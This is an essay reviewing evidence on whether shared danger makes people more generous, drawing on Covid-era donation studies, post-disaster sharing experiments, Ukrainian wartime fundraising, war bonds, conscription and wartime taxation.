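In most of these comparisons, exposed donors are those who live near people who are dying. Many of these donors lost neither their health nor their income. Adena and Harke found that people gave less if they had lost money in the pandemic, if their health had suffered badly, or if they feared that it would. People whose income had stayed the same and people whose health had suffered somewhat gave the most.

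De Alessi's account, in which a disaster changes people's needs but not how much they care, would predict this. A neighbour who was spared can afford to be generous, while a waiter who has just lost his job may need the £1 more than he did before.

For *Charitable Giving in Times of Covid-19* (2023), Litofcenko, Meyer and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people in Germany and Austria about their gifts in the year before March 2020 and the year after. About 77% had not changed how much they gave, 12% had given more and 11% had given less. Most of those who hadn't changed gave nothing in either year. People distressed by the pandemic were more likely than others to have changed their giving, in either direction, while people hurt financially were more likely to have cut back.

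Litofcenko and colleagues explain the split with terror management theory, a psychological account of how people cope with knowing they will die. According to the theory, people first try to push an immediate threat away and look after themselves. Once they feel safer, they look for ways to belong to something that will outlast them, and giving is one of these. The theory can account for both the rise and the fall in giving, which is a weakness here because the researchers had no separate measure of whether people felt safe again and inferred it from whether they gave.

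Over six days, as Covid cases climbed, Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked people in southern Spain how they would split a €100 prize with a charity. People aged 30 and over gave less in the last three days than in the first three. Six days is a short time, and Adena and Harke point out that the economic outlook was changing along with the number of cases.

Hoarding is the clearest evidence of selfishness under threat, though hoarders may still care about others. Fridman and colleagues cite surveys from 35 countries in which people who felt more threatened were more likely to stockpile goods, although governments had asked them not to. Their own data could not show whether generous donors also hoarded masks. If everyone buys as usual, the shop has enough for all, but a shopper who expects others to clear the shelves does best to buy first. As in a stag hunt, cooperation breaks down when people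 stop trusting one another, and a frightening threat can cause this even if nobody has become less kind.

### Money that stays at home

In *The Intensive Margin of Altruism*, Jaimovich (2024) found that health charities in areas of England and Wales with above-median Covid death rates received about 19% more in donations in 2022 than their average for 2015 to 2019. Health charities in other areas received 3% more. Legacies and investment income showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that charities in hard-hit areas were doing better for other reasons. Some Covid gifts may have come at the expense of causes further away.

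Donations to other kinds of charity grew less in hard-hit areas. Jaimovich estimates that they grew by about 7% in an area at the 75th percentile for death rate and by about 12% in one at the 25th. He suggests that people in hard-hit areas had lost income or had moved gifts from other causes to health. He didn't know where the donors lived, and a Londoner may have given to a hospital charity in a hard-hit town, so the 19% doesn't measure what exposed donors did.

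In *Do crises increase parochialism?*, Jaimovich, Smith and Xu (2025) used records of 64,417 people who gave through accounts with the Charities Aid Foundation from 2015 to 2022. In areas with high Covid death rates, the share of gifts going to charities that worked only locally rose by about 0.7 percentage points more than elsewhere. For a donor who gave the average £2,205 a year, that is about £15.

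Their model shows how this can happen even if people care no more about their own area than before. Donors enjoy giving to each cause, enjoy it more when the need is greater, and enjoy each further pound to the same cause a little less. Under one plausible assumption about how fast the enjoyment wears off, the ratio of local to other gifts rises in proportion to the ratio of local to other need. Before the pandemic, the average donor gave roughly 17.5% of her money locally. If she thought local need had risen 5% more than need elsewhere, she would raise that share to about 18.2%, an increase close to the actual one.

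The timing also suggests that people were responding to need. The extra shift in hard-hit areas was largest in the first year of the pandemic, at 0.9 percentage points. In the second year it was 0.35 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A lasting change in whom people cared about should have faded more slowly. The shift was larger where people felt a strong sense of belonging to their community, and areas that lost the most economically did not turn towards local charities.

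Donors in hard-hit areas also responded less to distant disasters. In the three months after an appeal by the Disasters Emergency Committee, the chance that a donor gave to one of its charities normally rose by about two percentage points. After the pandemic began, the rise was 0.3 points smaller in hard-hit areas than elsewhere, and it remained smaller there when Pakistan flooded in 2022. The gap is small, but it doesn't fit the idea that suffering makes people more sympathetic to sufferers everywhere.

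Adena and Harke found no such turn inwards. Their participants could split each gift between Save the Children's work in Britain and its work in poorer countries, and people in hard-hit areas did not give a larger share to Britain. But "Britain" may be too broad to count as home for someone worried about their local food bank.

### Before and after a cyclone

Natural disasters make it easier to tell who suffered and who did not, but researchers rarely know how generous the victims were beforehand. *Property Damage and Exposure to Other People in Distress* (Vardy and Atkinson, 2019) is an exception. The researchers had run four sharing games with 164 people in the Pacific islands of Vanuatu before Cyclone Pam struck in 2015, and they ran the games again with the same people about four months after the storm.

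The islanders had become less generous to both their own group and outsiders, and when they had to share between the two, they favoured their own more than before. The more property people had lost, the less they gave and the more they favoured their own group. But those who had seen more of other people's distress gave more to both groups, which is the only response here that looks like catastrophe compassion.

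These opposite responses could explain why studies of disasters reach such different results. A study with many survivors who saw suffering but lost little themselves should find a rise in generosity, while one with many homeless people should find a fall. Castillo and Carter's 2011 research on Hurricane Mitch in Honduras fits this reasoning, since moderate losses helped people to cooperate and extreme losses undermined cooperation. If that pattern is general, people facing a total threat may not be the ones who give the most. However, the Hondurans had already suffered their losses, and giving could no longer prevent them.

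In Italy, people inside and outside earthquake damage zones gave almost the same amount. In *Understanding post disaster prosociality*, Pancotto, Giardini and Righi (2024) ran a public goods game with 252 people from seven towns, some inside and some outside the official damage zones of the 2012 and 2016 earthquakes. Each player had 40 tokens, worth €1.60 in total, and the experimenters doubled whatever players put into the pot. People inside the damage zones gave 25.55 tokens on average and people outside gave 25.34. The researchers report a significant difference, but their test detects any difference in the distribution of contributions, not just in the average.

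Players whose homes had been damaged gave more, 31 tokens against 25. But the earthquakes had badly damaged or destroyed the homes of only 19 of the 252 players, and part of the difference disappears after adjusting for age. Many people who had lost their homes had left the area, so the experiment could not include them. If less cooperative families were quicker to leave, those who stayed would look generous even if the earthquakes had not made anyone more generous.

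Public aid could also account for some of the difference. The boundary of the Italian damage zone determines who can get government money for rebuilding, so people inside it had received help as well as a shock. Becchetti, Castriota and Conzo (2017), in *Disaster, Aid and Preferences*, studied the effect of aid directly. Seven years after the 2004 tsunami, they visited 380 borrowers of a small-loans organisation on the south coast of Sri Lanka. Some of the borrowers divided 900 rupees, about half a typical participant's monthly food spending, between themselves and an anonymous partner. Those harmed by the tsunami gave less than those it had spared and, as recipients, expected less.

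Among the victims, those with a damaged house or an injured relative gave more than those who had lost only business property. They had also received more help. About 44% of people with damaged houses had received money, compared with 23% of those with only business losses, and there were similar gaps for food and medicine. Becchetti and colleagues think that people who had received kindness from strangers passed it on. Victims lived nearer the sea than non-victims, 3.5 kilometres from it on average against 10.7, and were about five years older. The two groups of victims were much more alike, so comparing them gives better evidence, although losing a house is also a different experience from losing a workshop.

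Age may also change the response. *Heterogenous effects of the Great East Japan earthquake on prosociality* reports that damage from the 2011 earthquake made younger people more helpful and older people less helpful. The researchers relied partly on survey answers and partly on whether people sent New Year's cards, which mostly go to family and friends.

The studies differ a good deal in what they can show, mainly because only some of them observed the same people before the danger arrived:

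| Study | Danger | Same people observed beforehand? | Giving by people who shared the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues, gifts | Covid, United States | Only donors who gave more than once | About 30% higher by county |
| Fridman and colleagues, sharing game | Covid, United States | Mostly, but only from March 2020 | 8 to 13% higher |
| Adena and Harke | Covid, England | No | Higher in hard-hit areas, lower among people with losses |
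| Jaimovich and colleagues | Covid, Britain | Yes, from 2015 | A slightly larger share to local charities |
| Litofcenko and colleagues | Covid, Germany and Austria | No, people recalled their earlier gifts | 12% gave more, 11% gave less |
| Vardy and Atkinson | Cyclone, Vanuatu | Yes | Lower |
| Pancotto and colleagues | Earthquakes, Italy | No | The same by area, higher among people with damaged homes |
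| Becchetti and colleagues | Tsunami, Sri Lanka | No | Lower |

### After war and terrorist attacks

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), by Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, brings together nearly 20 studies covering more than 40 countries. It finds that people who had been through more violence tended afterwards to join local groups and attend meetings more often than less affected people from the same country. They also tended to behave more generously in experiments. Many scholars had long assumed that war destroys trust.

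Nearly all these studies began after the fighting, so researchers could not observe the same people beforehand. Christopher Blattman partly got around this problem in northern Uganda, where rebels had abducted young people on a large scale, with little regard for who they were. Those who returned were more likely than others to vote and to become community leaders. Because the rebels had not chosen people for their public spirit, it is harder to argue that the former captives had always been more public-spirited. However, the study could include only those who survived and could be found.

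A study of Nepal's civil war by Gilligan, Pasquale and Samii (2014) shows how private escape can produce the same result. People in communities that had seen more violence gave more in several games, and the researchers found signs of two causes. Less sociable people were more likely to flee, leaving more cooperative people behind, and people with few ways of leaving banded together to cope. Only the second cause involves people becoming more cooperative. Both could be at work in any threatened town that people are free to leave, including Fargo.

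Bauer and colleagues were less sure how far the generosity extends. In experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone, some of the same researchers had found that war made people share more equally with members of their own group but not with outsiders. The effect was strongest in people who lived through the war between the ages of about seven and twenty. According to Jaimovich and colleagues, the 2016 review still treats the evidence of bias towards one's own group as somewhat speculative, because too few studies define outsiders consistently or at all.

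But in an experiment in Kenya, Becchetti and colleagues found that people who had suffered in the political violence of 2007 were less trustworthy towards others. A later review by the political scientist Charlotte Fiedler found that violence often lowers people's trust in one another, even where it draws them into politics. Lower trust and greater participation don't necessarily conflict. Someone may work harder for a village committee because she no longer trusts strangers or the state to protect her, as Hirshleifer's idea of a community as an alliance would lead us to expect.

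Terrorist attacks kill far fewer people than wars but can frighten a whole country. Claude Berrebi and Hanan Yonah reported in 2016 that charitable giving in Israeli tax records rose after attacks. Israel is so small that it is hard to separate people who feared another attack from people who sympathized with the victims. Tax records also leave out donated blood, volunteered time and cash put in collection boxes, which may be what people give first after an attack.

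### Who gives more, and for how long

An increase in giving could come from people who rarely gave before or from regular donors giving more. On Charity Navigator, people who gave more than once made up 32% of donors in 2020. Their gifts were only 1 to 3% larger when people in their county were dying of Covid-19, and only the largest of these increases was clearly more than chance. Their gifts to human services, such as food banks and homeless shelters, grew by 7 to 8%, while their gifts to other causes did not fall.

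These modest figures are hard to reconcile with the 30% rise by county unless most of the extra money came from other people. Part of the gap may come from the way giving was measured, because the comparison of repeat donors seems to cover only the size of each gift and would miss people who gave the same amount more often. Some newcomers to the website may already have been giving to charity in other ways. Someone who usually put $20 in a church collection or a bell-ringer's kettle could not do so during a lockdown and may have given online instead.

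In the survey by Litofcenko and colleagues, almost equal numbers of people started and stopped giving. Of the respondents who had given nothing in the year before the pandemic, 192, or about one in seven, gave in its first year. Another 193 people stopped giving, about a third of those who had given before. Some of this may be ordinary turnover, since people often give one year and not the next, and the researchers had no earlier pair of years for comparison. Some respondents may also have forgotten their gifts, since only about 28% said they had given in the year before the pandemic, while the researchers put the usual share at around half in Germany and two-thirds in Austria. Religious people and people with higher incomes were over-represented among those who raised their gifts, much as they usually are among donors.

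Large surges in giving, like those after British appeals for disasters abroad, may therefore depend more on outsiders than on people exposed to the danger. The comparison with Covid is imperfect, because those appeals came with hours of broadcasting and raised money for a few named charities, whereas Covid affected every charity at once. Exposed people may also give in ways that no charity records, such as shopping for a neighbour who can't go out. Neither the surveys of gifts nor the sharing games measure this kind of help.

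It is harder to say how long the extra generosity lasts, because few researchers measure it again later. Fridman and colleagues could no longer make a good comparison between American counties with and without Covid deaths after April 2020, because so few had none. In England and Wales, the gap between health charities in hard-hit and other areas remained in 2022, but nobody knows how much of it was due to local generosity. Li and colleagues (2013) studied Chinese children over a longer period. A month after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, nine-year-olds shared more than children of that age had before it, and six-year-olds shared less. Three years after the earthquake, children of both ages shared about as much as before it.

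Pancotto and colleagues suspected that time mattered in Italy too. In Marche, where they ran their experiment about a year after the earthquake, people inside the damage zone gave more than people outside it. In Emilia-Romagna, where about three years had passed, a town outside the zone had the highest average contribution. The two regions also differ in wealth and history, so this is only weak evidence that time made the difference.

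The longest-lasting effects appear after wars and after the tsunami in Sri Lanka. Researchers have found differences years after wars ended, and the lasting effect of the tsunami was a loss of generosity. A war can last for years and may force people to rely on one another throughout, which would give habits of cooperation time to form. A cyclone, by contrast, is over in a day, and most of what follows is replacing what people lost.

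## How countries pay for survival in war

War is closer to a total threat than any flood, because invaded people can lose their homes, their state and their lives at once. Wars also leave good records, because governments count the money and soldiers they raise. Ukraine's records since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 are especially useful. Charities there collect money for weapons while the state taxes, borrows and conscripts, so we can compare what people give freely with what the law requires.

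### Gifts for weapons

*Charitable Giving in Wartime* (Klymak, Kosenko and colleagues, 2025) analyses almost 2.9 million gifts to Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian charity that buys drones, vehicles and thermal sights for the army. The charity lists every gift on its website, and the study covers those made from the start of the invasion to the end of 2023. About 85% of donors are Ukrainians living in Ukraine, who face the danger themselves, and another 10% are Ukrainians abroad.

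These donors get no obvious reward. A gift earns no interest, and a mother cannot direct her money to her son's brigade. Most donors stay anonymous, so nobody can praise them or punish the people who give nothing. Economists would normally expect free-riding in these conditions.

Klymak and colleagues compared donations on days with different numbers of civilian deaths. Russia may choose to strike a city, but the number of civilians killed on a given day depends largely on chance, because missiles stray and air defences stop only some of them. One more civilian death raised donations to the charity by $4,860 to $6,992 that day, and by about $15,550 including the following days. These sums may be too high, because the estimated effect more than halved when the researchers added 279 control variables. That would put the same-day figure nearer $2,100 to $2,700.

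Donations rose less than proportionally with deaths. By the higher estimates, donations were about 19 to 28% higher on days with twice as many deaths. British disaster appeals raise a similar percentage more when a disaster kills twice as many people.

The extra giving peaked the day after an event and had disappeared by the tenth day. In the master's thesis *The Impact of War-Related Events on Individual Donations*, Poretskova (2023) quotes a co-founder of the Ukrainian bank monobank as saying that any collection lasts three days at most. On 10 October 2022, after a day of heavy shelling, an appeal called For Revenge began raising money for attack drones, and by evening Ukrainians had given over 227 million hryvnias (about $6 million) to foundations and volunteers for drones.

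The spikes in donations seem to reflect anger, grief or attention more than a judgment about what the money could achieve, since a drone is no more useful the day after a missile hits a block of flats than it was the week before. But a 1% rise in reports about the front line went with a 0.45% rise in donations, compared with only 0.11% for reports of missile attacks. Most of the charity's money goes to front-line units, so donors may have had some sense of where it would help.

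Klymak and colleagues think the invasion changed Ukrainians' preferences. It made most households poorer, yet more people gave, and they gave larger amounts. In a standard model of public goods, poorer people give less unless their preferences change. In 1967 Kunreuther concluded much the same about disasters, and De Alessi's reply to him also applies here. The model treats a hryvnia's worth of defence as equally valuable before and after the invasion. But another drone might have saved a platoon in 2022, when a year earlier it would have protected hardly anybody, so people could have given more without caring more about one another.

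Self-interest explains very little of this giving. About 30 million people share the protection that a drone provides, so a small donation barely makes the donor safer.

### About a hundredth of the cost

In the nearly two years from the invasion to the end of 2023, Come Back Alive received 10 billion hryvnias, or about 0.24% of Ukraine's annual GDP. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Ukraine's military spending at 37% of GDP in 2023 alone.

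Other channels collect more. Anyone with a monobank account can open a "jar", an online pot, and send the link to friends. *143 млрд грн донатів з 2022 року* (Ткачук, 2026), in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, reports totals the bank published in August 2026. Since the invasion, more than 15 million people had put 143 billion hryvnias into jars for the army, medicine, evacuation and other causes. The average gift was 390 hryvnias, or about $9, which works out to roughly 24 gifts per person over four and a half years.

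A committed minority gives much of this money. In 2025 about 1.8 million people a month gave through jars, according to data company Opendatabot's figures in razomua.media's *2025*. They gave 2.95 billion hryvnias a month in gifts averaging 392 hryvnias, or about four gifts each.

Jars took in 3.4 billion hryvnias in July 2026. The table sets a year of giving at that rate beside the other ways in which Ukrainians pay for the war:

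| Ukraine in 2026 | Billion hryvnias | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts through jars, at July's rate for a year | 41 | Gift |
| Government bonds that households held in June | about 150 | Loan |
| Personal income tax and military levy, as planned | 560 | Tax |
| Security and defence spending | 4,400 | |

The gifts come to less than 1% of the defence budget, and some of them pay for things other than defence. The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine, which is the source of the tax figure, allowed 2.8 trillion hryvnias for defence in its draft 2026 budget, or 27.2% of GDP, and said that all the money the state raised at home would go to the war. The government later increased the defence total to a record 4.4 trillion, according to a headline in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian government approves Budget Declaration for 2027-2029*. That is more than the 2.9 trillion of revenue it had planned for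 the whole state, and foreign governments cover much of the difference.

At July's rate, jars bring in about 0.4% of GDP a year. Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity in peacetime. The comparison is unfair to Ukrainians because they also give through other banks and in cash, they are much poorer, and many give their time or serve in the army. Even so, the danger has not raised voluntary giving enough to pay for a war.

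Giving rose sharply when the war began. Poretskova cites surveys by the Zagoriy Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, in which 86% of Ukrainians said they had given in early 2022. Donors reported giving an average of 9,730 hryvnias in the first four months of the war, compared with 1,042 in the whole of 2021. These figures rely on memory, and people may exaggerate their gifts in wartime, but the bank's records also point to a large rise.

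How well giving in Ukraine has lasted depends on the measure. The three best-known funds collected 18.75 billion hryvnias in 2023, almost half their 2022 total, according to hi-tech.ua's *During 2023, Ukrainians donated UAH 18.75 billion to the most popular funds* (2024). Giving through jars peaked later, at 4.7 billion hryvnias in December 2023, and has since fallen by about a quarter, or by more after inflation. Two large totals rose sharply in 2025, mainly because of foreign donors. Come Back Alive received over 31 billion hryvnias, more than seven times its 2024 total. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Come Back Alive Foundation plans to surpass record UAH 31 bln*, its director, Taras Chmut, attributed the growth largely to foreign governments and said that inside Ukraine the charity was "holding a plateau" with twice the effort. The central bank's account for gifts to the army grew from almost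 16 billion hryvnias to almost 97 billion, mainly because of European donors, including the governments of France, Denmark and Lithuania, according to Ukrinform's *Most donations to support Ukrainian forces in 2025 came from three countries*.

Donors also prefer some kinds of defence to others. In September 2026 the Prytula Foundation, another large Ukrainian charity, delivered a record 440 million hryvnias' worth of equipment, most of it for two big projects. It had only about 5 million for units' everyday requests, down from almost six times as much a year earlier, according to *Донаты на повседневные нужды военных сократились* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian television channel 24 Канал. Soldiers' need for generators, vehicles and satellite terminals had grown, but these are less newsworthy than drone strikes. Someone who cared only about winning would be just as willing to pay for a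 generator, so this looks like warm glow.

Taxes fall on everyone with a declared income, whether or not a cause appeals to them. In December 2024 Ukraine raised its military levy, a tax on personal income, from 1.5% to 5%. The government forecasts an average wage of 35,010 hryvnias a month at the start of its 2027–2029 plan. Someone earning that wage pays a levy of about 1,750 hryvnias, as much as four or five average gifts to a jar. The cost of the war is still rising. The draft budget for 2027 gave 4.885 trillion hryvnias, nearly 44% of GDP, to defence and security, according to h.ua's *Уряд схвалив проєкт держбюджету на 2027 рік* (2026). A revised version in November left €70 billion of the country's needs unfunded, according to УНН's *Ухудшение прогноза роста ВВП и 70 млрд евро непокрытых потребностей* (2026).

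### Loans that people had to be asked for

Ukrainian households lend the state more than they give it. In June 2026 they held a record $3.4 billion of government bonds, or 7.6% of the total, according to bne IntelliNews' *Grants mask a widening $20bn hole in Ukraine’s wartime budget, KSE says*. That is about as much as all gifts made through fundraising jars since 2022.

The war bonds of the two world wars were also loans, though posters presented them as sacrifices. During the Second World War, an American could buy a bond for $18.75 and collect $25 ten years later, a return of 2.9% a year. But prices rose by about 63% in the ten years after 1942, so the $25 from a bond bought that year was worth only $15.40 in 1942 dollars. The buyer had in effect lent $15.40 and given the other $3.35, probably without meaning to.

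Patriotism alone sold fewer bonds than governments claimed. In November 1914 Britain tried to borrow £350 million from the public. Newspapers reported a rush of buyers, but investors put up only about £91 million, and the Bank of England secretly covered much of the gap. Historians and Bank staff discovered this in the Bank's ledgers and published their findings in 2017. In *Capitalizing Patriotism*, Kang and Rockoff (2006) studied the Liberty Loans, which the United States sold in the First World War with the help of film stars and Boy Scouts. They concluded that patriotism did little to keep the interest rate low, and that tax exemptions and support from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, did most.

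Personal requests did more than posters to sell war bonds. "Some Principles of Mass Persuasion" (1949), by the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright, summarizes surveys that the American government commissioned during its bond drives in the Second World War. Most people knew about the bonds and approved of them, but many bought only when someone came to their workplace or their door and asked. People were much more likely to buy if a canvasser had approached them. Cartwright also thought that a request worked better when it named a definite act, such as buying an extra $100 bond, than when it praised bonds in general.

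Canvassers may have gone first to the factories and streets where people had money, so some of the gap probably reflects who was asked rather than the effect of asking. But the result agrees with the bell-ringer experiment outside the Boston supermarket. If people still had to be asked in person during a total war, the danger had not removed the ordinary obstacles to giving. Canvassing at work also let colleagues see who refused.

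The sociologist Robert Merton studied a radio appeal for war bonds in *Mass Persuasion* (1946). On 21 September 1943 the singer Kate Smith appealed repeatedly on CBS for about 18 hours and brought in some $39 million in pledges. Merton and his colleagues interviewed 100 listeners at length and surveyed nearly a thousand New Yorkers. Listeners believed she was sincere, and many felt obliged by her exhaustion, since she was giving up something for the soldiers while they sat at home. She hardly mentioned that bonds were a good investment, which Merton thought was wise because talk of profit would have spoiled the sense of sacrifice.

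Some of the buyers Merton's team interviewed had already intended to buy another bond, so the broadcast mainly affected when they bought it. The $39 million therefore includes some lending that would have happened later anyway. The drive also had no control group, and by the time of the interviews, people had a reason to describe their purchases as noble.

People may lend a state more in war if it helped them in peacetime. *From Welfare to Warfare*, a study of the United States, found that in places where the New Deal of the 1930s had brought more welfare spending, people bought more war bonds after 1941, more men volunteered, and a larger share of soldiers won medals for heroism. To rule out the possibility that more welfare had simply gone to places that were already patriotic, the study used only the part of the spending that could be predicted from droughts and from politicians' seats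 on congressional committees.

Drought is an imperfect tool for isolating the effect of welfare, because it also ruined farmers, whose sons may have enlisted for the pay. The bond sales are more convincing evidence, since poor people would normally lend less. If the finding is right, welfare spending partly secures later cooperation, and taxpayers who resent it in peacetime may be better defended in war because of it.

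### Keynes and the rule of the road

In *How to Pay for the War* (1940), the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that voluntary saving would not be enough for Britain, however patriotic people were. A country at war has full employment and high wages, but much of what it makes goes to the army, so people have money to spend and too little to buy.

Suppose each worker in a country earns £100 and produces £100 worth of goods, of which the army takes £40 worth. If the workers all spend their full £100 on the remaining goods, prices rise by two-thirds and each worker still gets only £60 worth at the old prices. The extra £40 goes to the owners of firms, who can lend it to the state and collect interest after the war. If the workers each save £40 instead, prices don't rise. They get the same goods and also have £40 each to spend after the war, so they are better off if they all save.

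A worker acting alone does not have that choice. If she saves £40 while everyone else spends, prices rise anyway. Her remaining £60 buys only £36 worth of goods, and her savings are worth £24 at the new prices. If everyone else saves, she can spend her whole £100 at the old prices. So if she would rather have goods now than later, she will spend in either case. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though nobody is asked to give anything away.

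Keynes argued that a saver cannot protect himself from rising prices if others go on spending, just as a driver cannot avoid accidents by keeping to the rule of the road if other drivers ignore it. He wanted the state to hold back part of everyone's pay and return it after the war, with family allowances to protect the poor. In 1941 the British government adopted a small version of the plan. It raised the standard rate of income tax to 50% and treated part of the extra tax as a debt to the taxpayer. It was still repaying some of these debts in the 1970s.

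Rationing worked on the same principle, since it stopped people from buying more than a fixed share. Many people cheated. The sociologist Marshall Clinard, who had worked for the American price-control agency, argued in *The Black Market* (1952) that established businesses committed most of the violations, not gangsters. The same family could buy war bonds and pay extra for illegal steak. The historian Mark Roodhouse, in *Black Market Britain* (2013), describes people who bought a little over their ration but thought it wrong to take a lot. His account suggests that a sense of fair shares limited the cheating as much as the police did.

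### Volunteers and conscripts

In war, people contribute their lives as well as money, and their lives may be the larger contribution. Britain entered the First World War without conscription, so its records show how far volunteers alone could fill an army.

About 2.5 million men volunteered between August 1914 and the end of 1915. The busiest weeks came about a month after war was declared, after newspapers reported that the British army was retreating from Mons in Belgium. More than 460,000 men volunteered in September 1914, but by December 1915 the monthly figure had fallen to about 55,000. The surge after the news from Mons is some of the best historical evidence that more people volunteer when a threat is more alarming.

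The fall in volunteering does not prove that the men who remained cared less than they had in 1914. The keenest men went first, so the pool of willing men shrank each month. Casualty lists had grown, and factories offered good wages. Not everyone in the first wave had enlisted out of public spirit, either. Some had just lost their jobs, some joined with friends in units raised from one town or trade, and some wanted to escape their neighbours' contempt.

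In autumn 1915 the British government made a last attempt to avoid conscription. Under a scheme run by Lord Derby, canvassers asked every eligible man to promise to serve when called. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, assured married men that single men would go first. Over two million men promised, but among those outside essential jobs, nearly two in five single men and more than half of married men did not. Parliament conscripted single men in January 1916 and married men that May.

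From then until the end of the war, conscription brought in roughly as many men as volunteering had. But by the end of June 1916 about 750,000 men had applied to local tribunals for exemption, nearly as many as had joined the army since the law took effect. Only about 16,000 men in the whole war refused as conscientious objectors, so most applicants did not object to the war itself. They wanted someone else to fight it, or thought their family or business could not spare them.

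Ukraine followed a similar sequence. Around 100,000 people joined its Territorial Defence Forces, a volunteer reserve, in the first two weeks of the invasion. The government also conscripted from the first day and barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country, which blocked the main way for individuals to escape the war. It has since let men under 23 leave, and in 2024 it lowered the age of conscription from 27 to 25.

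By 2026 draft avoidance was widespread. In August a member of parliament from the ruling party told a Ukrainian television channel that about 2 million men were evading the draft, according to РИА Новости's *Депутат Рады заявил о двух миллионах уклонистов на Украине* (2026). RIA Novosti is a Russian state agency and has an interest in publicising such a figure, but Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had given about the same number in January. Many of these men may only have ignored a summons or failed to update their records. Kushnir's *Ukrainians, Riot Police Clash In Latest Fight Over Recruitment Tactics, Military Morale*, published by Radio Free Europe, reports that a crowd clashed with police in a Kyiv suburb in November over allegations that recruiters had held and tortured men in a private house.

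Many of the same people surely give money and avoid the army. A gift of 390 hryvnias is an afternoon's pay, but a man who joins the infantry may be killed, so he can want his country to survive and still hope that others will do the fighting. Each person can partly avoid a threat that the nation cannot, and a selfish man would stay out of the army for the reason Olson gave, that one more soldier barely changes the outcome.

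Russia is fighting a war that does not threaten its people with conquest, and it has relied mostly on men who sign contracts for high pay. Its one large call-up, in autumn 2022, drove hundreds of thousands of Russians abroad, according to York (2026) in *Ukraine reveals latest intelligence on Russia's mobilization plans*. Ukraine's President's Office said in August 2026 that Russia planned to mobilise another 600,000 because fewer men were volunteering. That claim comes from Russia's enemy, but the 2022 exodus is well documented.

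### Why people accept compulsion

Conscripts and taxpayers may be willing to contribute even though the law compels them. Suppose that a hundred men in a town would each fight if enough others did. Ten will go whatever happens, thirty will go once ten have gone, and the remaining sixty will go only once fifty have. Without conscription, only forty men go. If the state conscripts ten of the remaining sixty, the total reaches fifty, and the other fifty then go willingly. Ninety of the hundred serve willingly, but fifty of them would not have gone without conscription.

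Asquith's promise to the married men addressed this kind of doubt. The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), called such willingness contingent consent. People comply with a burdensome demand if they trust the government and believe that others are also doing their share. On this account, compulsion forces free-riders to contribute and assures willing contributors that others will contribute too.

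Danger seems to make people more willing to accept conscription. In Gallup polls, support for a military draft in the United States rose from under 40% in late 1939 to around two-thirds in the summer of 1940, after Germany had conquered France. The United States was still at peace, and most of those who favoured a draft would not have been called up themselves, because they were women or too old.

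Australia is a counterexample. In October 1916 and December 1917, its government asked voters to approve conscription for service overseas, and they narrowly refused both times, with about 52% and 54% against. More than 400,000 Australians still volunteered for the war. Germany was on the other side of the world, so Australians were more like outside donors than the British were. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because New Zealand was just as far away and conscripted men without a referendum. Britain did not hold a referendum either, and nobody knows how its voters would have chosen.

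Taxes can gain acceptance in the same way. In Gallup polls, 85% of Americans called their income tax fair in early 1943 and 90% in early 1944, although the war had made tens of millions of people pay it for the first time. By early 1946, after the war, the share had fallen to 62%. Rates on the previous year's income had hardly changed, so the fall was probably due to the end of the danger.

Researchers would rather know whether people pay a tax than whether they call it fair, since calling it fair requires no sacrifice. Feldman and Slemrod (2009), in *War and taxation*, argue that a military threat leads citizens to identify with their country, which makes them more willing to pay the taxes they owe. The state could then spend less on enforcement. They add that an unpopular war may have the opposite effect. Geys and Konrad (2016), in *Patriotism and Taxation*, make a similar argument about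 patriotism in both peace and war.

War's effect on people's willingness to pay tax is hard to isolate because wars also change how governments collect it. The United States began deducting income tax from most workers' pay in 1943, and Britain did so in 1944. Workers whose employers deduct the tax have little chance to cheat, even if they are unwilling to pay. Higher tax rates also make cheating more profitable for people who still can. A better test would compare people who fill in their own returns in threatened and unthreatened regions, as researchers compared counties with and without Covid deaths.

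People do not always accept taxes when they face a threat. *The Price of Conflict*, a review in the Michigan Law Review of a history of American war taxes, contrasts the two sides in the Civil War. Abraham Lincoln's government overcame Northern resistance to higher taxes. The Confederacy, which faced the destruction of its state and its slave economy, resisted central taxation until it was too late. It printed money instead, and prices rose about ninetyfold. Central taxes might have saved the new country, but its leaders had seceded partly in the name of states' rights, and such taxes conflicted with that principle.

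### Who pays, and what they get back

If people accept sacrifice because others share it, they should object when the rich escape it. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage build on this idea in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which covers 20 countries over two centuries. They argue that democracies tax the rich heavily when the government has treated people unequally in some other way, not merely because inequality is high or poor people can vote. Mass conscription is the clearest example, because the young and the poor risk their lives while factory owners profit from war orders. In both world wars, politicians and unions demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men.

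Countries that fought in the First World War raised their top income tax rates much more on average than countries that stayed out. The top American rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and the top British rate rose from about 8% before the war to over 50% just after it.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that a wartime government's need for money doesn't by itself explain why the tax burden moved towards the rich, because a state can also tax everybody or borrow. But top rates can also rise steeply in peacetime. The United States raised its highest rate from 25% to 63% in 1932, during the Depression. The First World War also coincided with wider voting rights, stronger labour parties and fear of revolution, any of which could have raised taxes on the rich. In 2019 the political scientist Lukas Haffert asked whether the destruction that wars cause, rather than the mobilisation of armies, drove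 the change.

Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of British social policy in the Second World War, made a similar claim about welfare. In *Problems of Social Policy* (1950) he described how bombing and evacuation exposed poverty that comfortable people had not seen, and how the government responded with free school meals and hospital care for groups that had not had them. He thought that because bombs fell on rich and poor alike, people came to favour services that were open to everyone. In a later essay he added a more practical reason, that the more a war depends on the cooperation of ordinary people, the more a government must do to win their cooperation.

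This fits the insurance argument for welfare, because the Blitz put well-off people at risk too. But the danger ended in 1945, and the welfare state grew afterwards. Fear of bombs cannot explain why voters wanted a National Health Service in 1948, unless the war had changed what they thought they owed one another or shown them that the state could provide one.

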